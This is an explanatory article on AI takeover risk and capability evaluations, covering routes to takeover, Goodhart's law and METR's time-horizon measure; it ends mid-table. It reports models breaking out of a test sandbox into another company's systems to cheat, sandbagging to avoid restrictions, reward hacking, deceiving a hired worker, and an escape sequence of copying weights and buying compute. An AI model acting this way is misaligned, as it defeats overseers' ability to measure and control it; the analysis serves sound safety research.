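# Which capability evaluations bear on AI takeover risk, and what happens when benchmarks become targets

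## Takeover risk, capability tests and the ways a score can mislead

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over decisions or resources against the will of the people responsible for them. It is the active form of loss of control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses that term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the passive form, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control even though no system has worked against them. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

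Part of that disagreement is about what AI systems can do, and tests bear on it directly. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and it includes the tasks, tools, instructions and grading. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Many tests also use a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should build tests for harm on an extreme scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few such tests existed at the time. A score in mathematics or programming can still matter for takeover, but only if a takeover would need the ability being tested.

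### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues name two conditions for a takeover besides capability. The model must have a harmful propensity, meaning that it tends to do harm when it has the choice, and its deployment environment must give it an opening. The risk from the environment depends on how important the surrounding systems are, which channels the model can act through, and which actions it has permission to take. The same model may therefore pose very different risks as a customer-service chatbot and as an agent with free access to a cloud account.

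Shevlane and colleagues propose dangerous-capability evaluations to test what a model can do and alignment evaluations to test what it tends to do. They expect alignment to be harder to test, because good behaviour in a mild test is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had a real chance to gain influence. Their rule of thumb is therefore to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals nobody gave it. Under this rule, a capability test measures whether a model could do such harm under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so a worrying result is no evidence that it would.

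Capability and propensity do not always go together. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the examples of a model that obediently helps a criminal and another that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful. Both were present in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

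### Three routes to takeover

A route to takeover is a sequence of steps by which AI systems could take control, each step requiring certain capabilities. Without a route in mind, nobody can judge whether a test result matters. Three routes require different enough capabilities to be named separately.

On the research route, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI. This speeds up progress, an effect known as AI research acceleration, and leaves people less time to test each new model before the next one arrives. Because staff cannot keep pace, they also hand more of the checking to AI systems. Oversight fails once staff can no longer tell whether a model that trains or checks its successor does so faithfully. All of this can happen on the company's own computers. The route requires skill in AI research and the ability to work independently for long stretches. To exploit its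 position, a model must also be able to do subtly bad work that passes review. Shevlane and colleagues had this kind of risk in mind when they suggested that developers test a model even before using it internally as a coding assistant, for instance for the ability to plant subtle vulnerabilities in code.

On the escape route, a system gets out of its developer's computers and sustains itself elsewhere. It has to find and exploit a weakness, copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtain computing power and withstand attempts to shut it down. Shevlane and colleagues imagine a model that earns money through online piecework or ransomware, buys cloud computing with the proceeds and runs many other AI systems. These steps are concrete enough to test one at a time. A copy running on a rented server would still be far from a takeover, because it would need to gather much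 greater resources.

On the inside route, an AI system doesn't need to break out, because an organisation gives it access to code, accounts, money or internal advice in order to use it. A system with goals of its own could then slant the advice, hold back information, or persuade staff to widen its permissions until withdrawing them would be very disruptive. Bengio and colleagues point out that competition may push organisations to cut back on safeguards such as narrow permissions, which would make this easier. There is no sharp line between the inside route and passive loss of control, but on the inside route the system acts against the will of the people in charge. This route is also the hardest to cover with a benchmark, because few of the abilities it requires are verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose success a program can check automatically and quickly.

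Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues list seven that could enable loss of control. Both groups say their lists are not exhaustive. The last column below is an inference from the descriptions and is not part of either list.

| Dangerous capability (2023 list) | What it includes | Nearest entry in the 2026 list | Route that leans on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
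| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks; evading detection; planting bugs | None of its own | Escape |
| Deception | Believable falsehoods; predicting the effect of a lie; impersonating a human | Deception; theory of mind | Inside |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting beliefs, even towards untrue ones; getting people to act as they otherwise would not | Persuasion | Inside |
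| Political strategy | The social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence | Theory of mind, in part | Inside |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones | None | None in particular |
| Long-horizon planning | Plans with many dependent steps, adapted to obstacles and to unfamiliar settings | Agentic capabilities | All three |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, adapting existing ones, making AI developers much more productive | None | Research |
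| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and deployment apart; knowledge of itself and its surroundings | Situational awareness | All three |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out, exploiting gaps in monitoring, earning money, acquiring computing power | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Escape |

The seventh entry in the 2026 list is oversight evasion, behaviour that circumvents or disables monitoring. The 2023 list has no separate entry for it and splits it between cyber-offence and self-proliferation. Weapons acquisition appears only in the 2023 list, partly because that list also covers human misuse. A more important difference is that the 2026 list omits AI development. Bengio and colleagues do say that automating AI research could accelerate loss of control, but anyone who chose tests only from their seven entries would leave out the central ability of the research route.

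No single capability in the table is enough for a takeover. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several, and they add that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks.

### From a score to a risk

Drawing a conclusion about takeover from a score takes several inferences. The first is that the score reflects an ability, which depends on construct validity, or whether the test measures the ability it is named after. A model may score well because its training data contained test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. It may score badly because nobody has yet found how to draw the ability out. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. There is also doubt about external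 validity, or whether a result holds outside the test's conditions, where tasks are messier and people push back.

The next inference is from having an ability to having a route to takeover. CSIS describes routes to harm in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the resources that actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and access. A model adds rungs to the ladder, and a test should check whether it adds the ones that were missing. For example, AI can write propaganda in any quantity, but that doesn't supply an audience that trusts it. CSIS wrote mainly about human actors, but the framework also applies to an AI system that acts for itself, whose ladder begins with the access people have given it. Even an impressive ability has little to do with takeover if it adds no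 missing rung on any route to it.

Between the route and an actual risk stand propensity and opportunity, and capability tests do not measure either.

### Ruling out danger and watching a trend

People use capability tests for two purposes, which require different things of the test. One is the rule-out argument, which infers that a model is safe because it fails a task easier than the harm in question. For example, the argument goes, if a model cannot pass a biology quiz, it can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from the months after OpenAI released o1-preview, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says companies implicitly rely on this logic.

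The argument is valid only if the harm requires the task. The models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers require of new customers. This failure is evidence that a model cannot rent servers in the ordinary way. It is much weaker evidence that the model cannot sustain itself after an escape, because it might run on stolen machines or get a person to pass the checks for it. Getting a person to help is plausible, since evaluators testing GPT-4 before its release used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people take on odd jobs. A task is a better candidate if every version of the route includes it. Completing a long plan with many dependent steps comes close, since it is hard to describe a takeover that doesn't involve this.

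The failure also has to come from a lack of ability, rather than from a poor harness, too few attempts or unhelpful instructions. If a model passes an easy task that the harm requires, that does not show whether it can do the other tasks involved.

The other use is to give warning by testing successive models and tracking how fast their scores approach a worrying level. METR's time horizon is one such measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. The tasks can be ones the harm doesn't require, as long as scores rise along with the dangerous ability. But the test must cover a wide range of difficulty, which Shevlane and colleagues recommend for this purpose, and progress must be fairly smooth. They warn that some capabilities appear only in larger models, so a trend drawn from smaller models would give no warning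 of them.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. It can then no longer support the rule-out argument, which depends on models failing the test. Transformer gives two examples. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a web search does not answer, came out in 2023, and models matched human performance within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biological research, came out in July 2024. By September, o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, where human experts with internet access scored about 79%. These results removed a reason for believing that models could not help make a weapon, though they did not show that models could. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that the models could meaningfully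 help novices make biological weapons.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops ways of controlling untrusted models, predicted in the same article that arguments from inability would fail within the next year. After the Hugging Face break-in, such an argument is hard to make for network attacks. In other areas, a tester can restore the argument with a harder task, but each replacement costs more to build and comes closer to the harm itself. Otherwise the claim has to become, as Chan puts it, that the model cannot do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard". Evidence for that claim comes from control evaluations, which assume that a model is trying to defeat the safeguards and measure whether it succeeds, so the results reflect the safeguards as much as the model.

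Saturation also makes a trend less reliable as a warning, though more gradually. The curve flattens as scores approach the maximum, and readers may mistake this for a slowdown in ability.

### Goodhart's law

Both uses assume that the link between score and ability does not change. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its link to what it measured once people or systems optimise for it. Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the popular wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

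Several different things can go wrong under that heading. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: whoever selects by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed its makers designed it for, so the worst storms look milder than they are.
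- Causal: someone acts on the measure without acting on the thing behind it. A teacher who alters the grades has taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another party with other goals responds to the measure. In a perhaps legendary story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional and extremal effects require only a choice among existing options, while the causal effect requires an intervention and the adversarial effect requires a second party. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure.

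All four can affect tests of AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a causal case in a reward model, a program that scores answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper set adversarial effects aside because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies. After July 2026, that assumption is no longer safe for the strongest models.

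### The simplest case, worked through

The regressional effect has an exact formula in the simplest case. Let a score M be the sum of a model's true ability G and an error e:

M = G + e

Suppose that G and e are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, where zero stands for the average model. The best estimate of G from M is then a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of the ability, that covariance is simply var(G), and the variance of M is var(G) + var(e). So the expected ability of a model with score M is

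E[G | M] = M · var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

If ability and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so models that score 3 have, on average, an ability of 1.5 and 1.5 of luck. If both variances are 1, about two thirds of these models have an ability between 0.8 and 2.2. With a more precise test, whose error variance is a quarter of the ability variance, models that score 3 have an average ability of 2.4.

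A higher score still goes with a higher expected ability here, so the top scorer is still the best choice, even though its score overstates its ability. *Embedded Agency* therefore treats this as the easiest form of the problem and advises "just use Bayes!", which here means applying the formula.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the result to errors that depend on ability. They consider all cases that score above a very high threshold and assume that ability varies more than error does. With independent errors, they recover the same fraction. If the ability variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.5, the fraction is 0.67; a covariance of 0.25 between ability and error lowers it to 0.63. They also prove that as the threshold rises, the correlation between score and ability among the cases above it shrinks towards zero, even though their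 expected ability keeps growing. The ranking of the top-scoring models is therefore a poor guide to their relative abilities.

The reassuring part depends on large errors being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when extreme errors are more common than extreme ability (the error has a "heavier tail"), the correlation between score and ability can turn negative among the top scores, and selecting more strictly then does harm. They add that, for errors of this kind, even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 may become counterproductive when one selects fewer than roughly the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

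The theorem does not literally apply to benchmark scores, because they stop at 100%, but the mechanism does. A loophole in the grading is a rare but huge error. If one of 1,000 versions of a model can earn full marks honestly and ten others get them through a loophole, someone who picks at random among the versions with full marks has a one in eleven chance of getting the capable one.

### Who moves the score, and in which direction

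The developer, the training process and the model under test can each optimise for a higher or lower score.

A developer who wants a high score can choose the harness that produces the best results, publish the best of many runs, or let test questions into the training data, by accident or on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberately training a model to pass an external safety audit with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer may instead want a low score, because a high one can lead to an obligation to take burdensome precautions. The developer can keep the score low without falsifying anything by using a weak harness and giving the model few attempts.

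Training can raise or lower a score without anyone intending it. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task, raises it. Safety training can lower it, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests scores low on a test made of them, even though it may still have the ability. For that reason, Shevlane and colleagues advise against testing only the finished model. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never fully achieves its stated objective, since data, model size and computing time are all finite, and that the stated objective only approximates what the developer wanted. They conclude that strong optimisation will plausibly turn against the developer's intent by default. The gap they describe is real and widely acknowledged, but their conclusion is an argument that depends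 on how likely very large errors are (the tails of the error distribution), which Majka and El-Mhamdi say still needs empirical study.

A model that can tell it is being tested can change its own score. The Hugging Face break-in was an attempt to raise a score. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, whether the model or its testers cause it.

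The direction of an error matters because an inflated score may saturate a test before the model has the ability, which discards a rule-out argument that was still sound, while a deflated score supports a rule-out argument that is false. The formula above corrects for neither, because it assumes that errors average zero. Suppose that ability and error have equal variances and that sandbagging takes 2 points off every score. The formula then gives a model that scores 1 an estimated ability of 0.5, when the right estimate is 1.5. Correcting for this bias requires knowing its size, and whoever causes it may have good reason to hide it.

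Keeping some test questions private, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, makes it harder to train on them. Shevlane and colleagues also describe a slower form of selection that this does not prevent. Developers who never train on a safety test will still abandon models that fail it. Over many generations, this favours training methods that produce models that pass, including methods whose models behave well only during testing.

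## METR's time horizon: how long a task a model can finish

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours on METR's measure succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because individual benchmarks saturated quickly and offered no common scale for comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025.

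People who expect general AI soon and people who expect a catastrophe now both routinely cite METR's chart of time horizons against release dates. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. Anyone using it to assess takeover risk also needs an argument about what a takeover would require.

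### From tasks to a number

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, an existing collection, and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. Kwa and colleagues added 66 single steps of a programmer's work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds, so that even a model as weak as GPT-2 would succeed at something. In one of these, which takes a person three seconds, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script. Among the longer tasks, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster takes eight hours. A program scores every task, and METR keeps most of the tasks private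 to keep them out of training data.

METR then times people doing the tasks. For HCAST, these were professionals with several years' experience in the relevant field, who earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts (an average that a few very slow attempts affect less). The paper drew on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks it relied on researchers' estimates instead.

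Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, with a simple harness that lets it write and run code. METR counts every run as either a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level, and a run that falls below it counts as a failure even if it made partial progress.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

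p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fit gives two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles.

For example, a model with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6 succeeds on a four-hour task, one doubling beyond its horizon, with probability σ(−0.6), or about 35%. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which p = 0.8. At that length, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so t is 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. Real models show a similar gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

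The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all. The formula gives the same model a 95% horizon of 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, though these are extrapolations, and Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates. Whether a takeover needs that reliability depends on the consequences of failure. An agent probing a network for weaknesses can often fail and try again. But a plan of ten steps that must all work the first time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts if each step has a 50% chance of success, and about nine times in ten if each has a 99% chance.

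### Why METR applies one number to several dangers

In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR considered three ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe: drastically speeding up AI research, copying itself and surviving outside anyone's control, or misleading the researchers testing it and sabotaging their work. The first is close to the research route, the second is close to the escape route, and the third is a step on both the research and inside routes. All three would take long stretches of independent technical work. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (relayed at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo 2025). METR reasoned that a model at this level was very unlikely to manage any of the three.

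A short time horizon can rule out several routes at once because they all require finishing long tasks. A long horizon doesn't show that a model can meet a route's other requirements. For example, the suite doesn't test whether a model can persuade staff to widen its permissions, and the inside route may need little programming. The measure covers the research route best, since many of the tasks are samples of AI researchers' work.

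The argument has also weakened as horizons have grown. METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would regularly assess the risk of loss of control at AI companies, combining capability tests and extrapolation with evidence from real-world impacts and information requested from the companies. For the first assessment, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Time horizons are no longer short enough to rule out such a deployment, so their main use now is to track a trend.

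### The trend and the end of the first suites

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes of human time.

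| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | 95% interval, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

On the new suite, the same older models had shorter time horizons and the newer ones had longer, so the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. Someone who wanted a faster or slower trend could get one through the choice of tasks, though METR did not alter the suite to produce a faster one.

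TH1.1 also began to run out of hard tasks almost immediately. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time in order to estimate that length. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed that the estimate was "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

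Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, draws a different lesson from the same estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. She does not take the 12-hour estimate literally and calls the benchmark nearly saturated, but she still decided that her forecast had been much too conservative. Both readings are reasonable, because a noisy measurement at the top of a suite is weak evidence of how long a model's horizon is, but a model has to be strong to get there. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, around the limit of what the suite could measure.

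### GPT-5.6 Sol: three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three estimates of its time horizon, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that METR reported in November, that gap equals about 16 months of AI progress. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed that horizon under one scoring method, but was not clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 under another.

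The spread is so large because of the logistic curve. Suppose β is 0.6 and the suite's longest tasks take 16 hours. A model that succeeds on 43% of them has a horizon of about 11 hours. At 78% the horizon is 71 hours, and at 92% it is 270 hours. So once a model solves most of the longest tasks, each further success adds a lot to the estimate, and fairly few disputed runs can determine it.

When a model cheats on some runs, no scoring rule removes the uncertainty about its time horizon. Counting those runs as failures is right only if the model could not have done the tasks honestly, but it may just have found a quicker way to the score. Leaving them out is right only if the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is hard. If they count as successes, the horizon partly measures how easy the scoring program is to fool.

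The low value is sensible for most purposes, since an employer wants the work done, not just approved by a program. But a rule-out argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and 11.3 hours isn't one. Finding an unintended way past a check is also a useful skill on the escape route, yet this scoring counts it as a failure.

METR removed or rewrote some tasks for TH1.1, partly because they were easy to reward-hack. This closes the known loopholes, but a stronger model may find others. The test therefore needs the most human inspection when models are too fast and too capable for people to inspect easily.

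### The November 2026 update and tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. It uses a new suite, TH2, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. On TH2, time horizons still grow exponentially and double about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). This is between the two TH1.1 doubling times, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The longer tasks have therefore not revealed any slowdown that the old suite's tasks were too short to show.

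METR also added tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two accounts of the first task that seem to conflict. It says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful to METR in practice. The ratings are the better guide because they are METR's own words and show improvement, whereas the staff's view that none was useful doesn't show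 how close the models came.

The gap between the two kinds of task plausibly comes from training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and it works best on tasks where success can be checked. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where answers are easy to check. It warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way. Keeping tasks private protects METR's measure against training on those tasks, but not against training on thousands of others of the same kind. Such training raises real ability at these tasks and also makes them less representative of everything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without anyone cheating or aiming at METR's score.

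Weak judgement is partly good news for the research route, because an AI system that cannot tell which experiment is worth running still needs people to choose, and that limits how far it can speed up research by itself. But it also makes AI systems poor reviewers of work that no program can check, including much of the work on making AI safe. Companies that use AI systems to review such work will be relying on judgement, the ability that has lagged. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so a change in judgement could go unnoticed for longer than a change in programming ability.

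### Is each doubling the same size?

A straight line on METR's chart suggests steady progress only if each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty. METR's formula assumes this, because it treats difficulty for an AI system as rising linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. The statistician William Fithian (2026) tested the assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Fithian replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and used item-response theory, the statistics behind school tests, to estimate how hard the tasks are for AI systems.

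The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. AI systems find tasks that take people half an hour only slightly harder than tasks that take a few minutes, so a small gain in ability raises a model's horizon across that whole range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

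This weakens any trend line that starts with GPT-4, whose horizon of 3.5 minutes lies near the beginning of the flat stretch. Part of the rapid growth up to early 2025 may come from the scale. The objection is weaker for later models, whose horizons are past 30 minutes, where Fithian's curve is nearly straight again. It also doesn't show that ability has grown slowly. Human time is a unit people understand, and no other unit is obviously more even. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, as a thermometer does, so a claim that progress is exponential always depends on the measure. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how well task length predicts difficulty, especially as suites add longer tasks.

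The times humans take to finish the tasks are uncertain, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), redoes the analysis without that assumption. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

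So the growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than the estimate for any one model, as Kwa and colleagues said from the start. This makes the measure harder to use for safety decisions, which usually depend on whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

### Tidy tasks and work inside AI companies

The oldest objection is that the tasks are too tidy. A program has to be able to score them, so they come with clear instructions and a definite end. Lee notes that real workplace tasks connect to other tasks and involve other people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

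Kwa and colleagues listed 16 ways in which real work is messier than a test, such as limited resources, novelty and real-time coordination, and counted how many applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. However, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. This is some evidence that messiness doesn't slow progress, but only for the lower half of the scale. A takeover attempt would be messier than any of these tasks, because the people in charge would be trying to stop it.

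In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often their AI agents succeed at tasks inside the companies, grouped by how long each task would take a person. He calculates that the agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. On METR's scale, one would expect horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam concludes that the charts are "badly misleading" about current abilities and their growth.

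The comparison is weaker because the six and nine hours are estimates, not METR measurements. They come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon. Under this rule, the time horizon doubles with about every five points. If the rule is off by ten points for the newest models, the estimated time horizon is off by a factor of four.

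The human times are also measured differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's own software to both contractors and the staff who maintain it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own experienced staff would need, their times would be shorter than METR's by a similar factor for the same task. Dividing Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of roughly two to eight times. Naam puts the difference between the human times at up to tenfold and argues that the gap is too large for it to explain. He is probably right that some of the gap has another cause, and messiness is the obvious candidate.

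His claim about growth is harder to dismiss. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for longer tasks. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those two bands, with each band's logarithmic midpoint as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon from the same fit rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

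Two bands are little data for fitting a curve, and its short end is extrapolated a long way from them. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, the calculation suggests how Naam and METR can reach different conclusions about the same year. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. Dependability on short tasks matters more for ordinary use, because someone has to check every result. For takeover, the ability to finish long tasks matters at least as much, since a system that can retry unnoticed doesn't need to be dependable.

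OpenAI's figures also vary widely between kinds of work that a single time horizon would average together. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. How much these agents speed up research depends on which of these tasks were holding the researchers back. Task length doesn't measure that, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses the speed-up using evidence from inside a company.

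## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Of the abilities that tests cover, skill at AI research probably bears most directly on takeover risk, because it can improve the others. Better hacking helps a system escape but does little to make it more persuasive, whereas a system that helps build its successor may improve the successor's hacking, planning and persuasion at the same time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

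The pace also matters because checking takes calendar time. If a company needs three months to test a new model and fix the problems it finds, doubling the pace doubles how much abilities change in that time. AI systems can speed up safety research too, so a faster pace doesn't have to weaken oversight, but a company would have to choose to use them for that.

One argument against a large speedup is that AI research depends on computing power. Researchers have to train models to test new ideas, and the available chips limit how fast they can do this. AI systems could propose many more ideas, but testing them would still require waiting for chips. Easy improvements also run out, so each further gain takes more work. METR held roughly this view when it began its study of Anthropic. Its staff thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because something else would probably have to increase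 greatly to offset diminishing returns and the dependence on ever more computing power.

### The task benchmarks

The first attempts to measure models' ability to speed up AI research tested them on individual research tasks. These were OpenAI's MLE-bench (October 2024), METR's RE-Bench (November 2024) and OpenAI's PaperBench (April 2025).

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | How the score works | Results at release |
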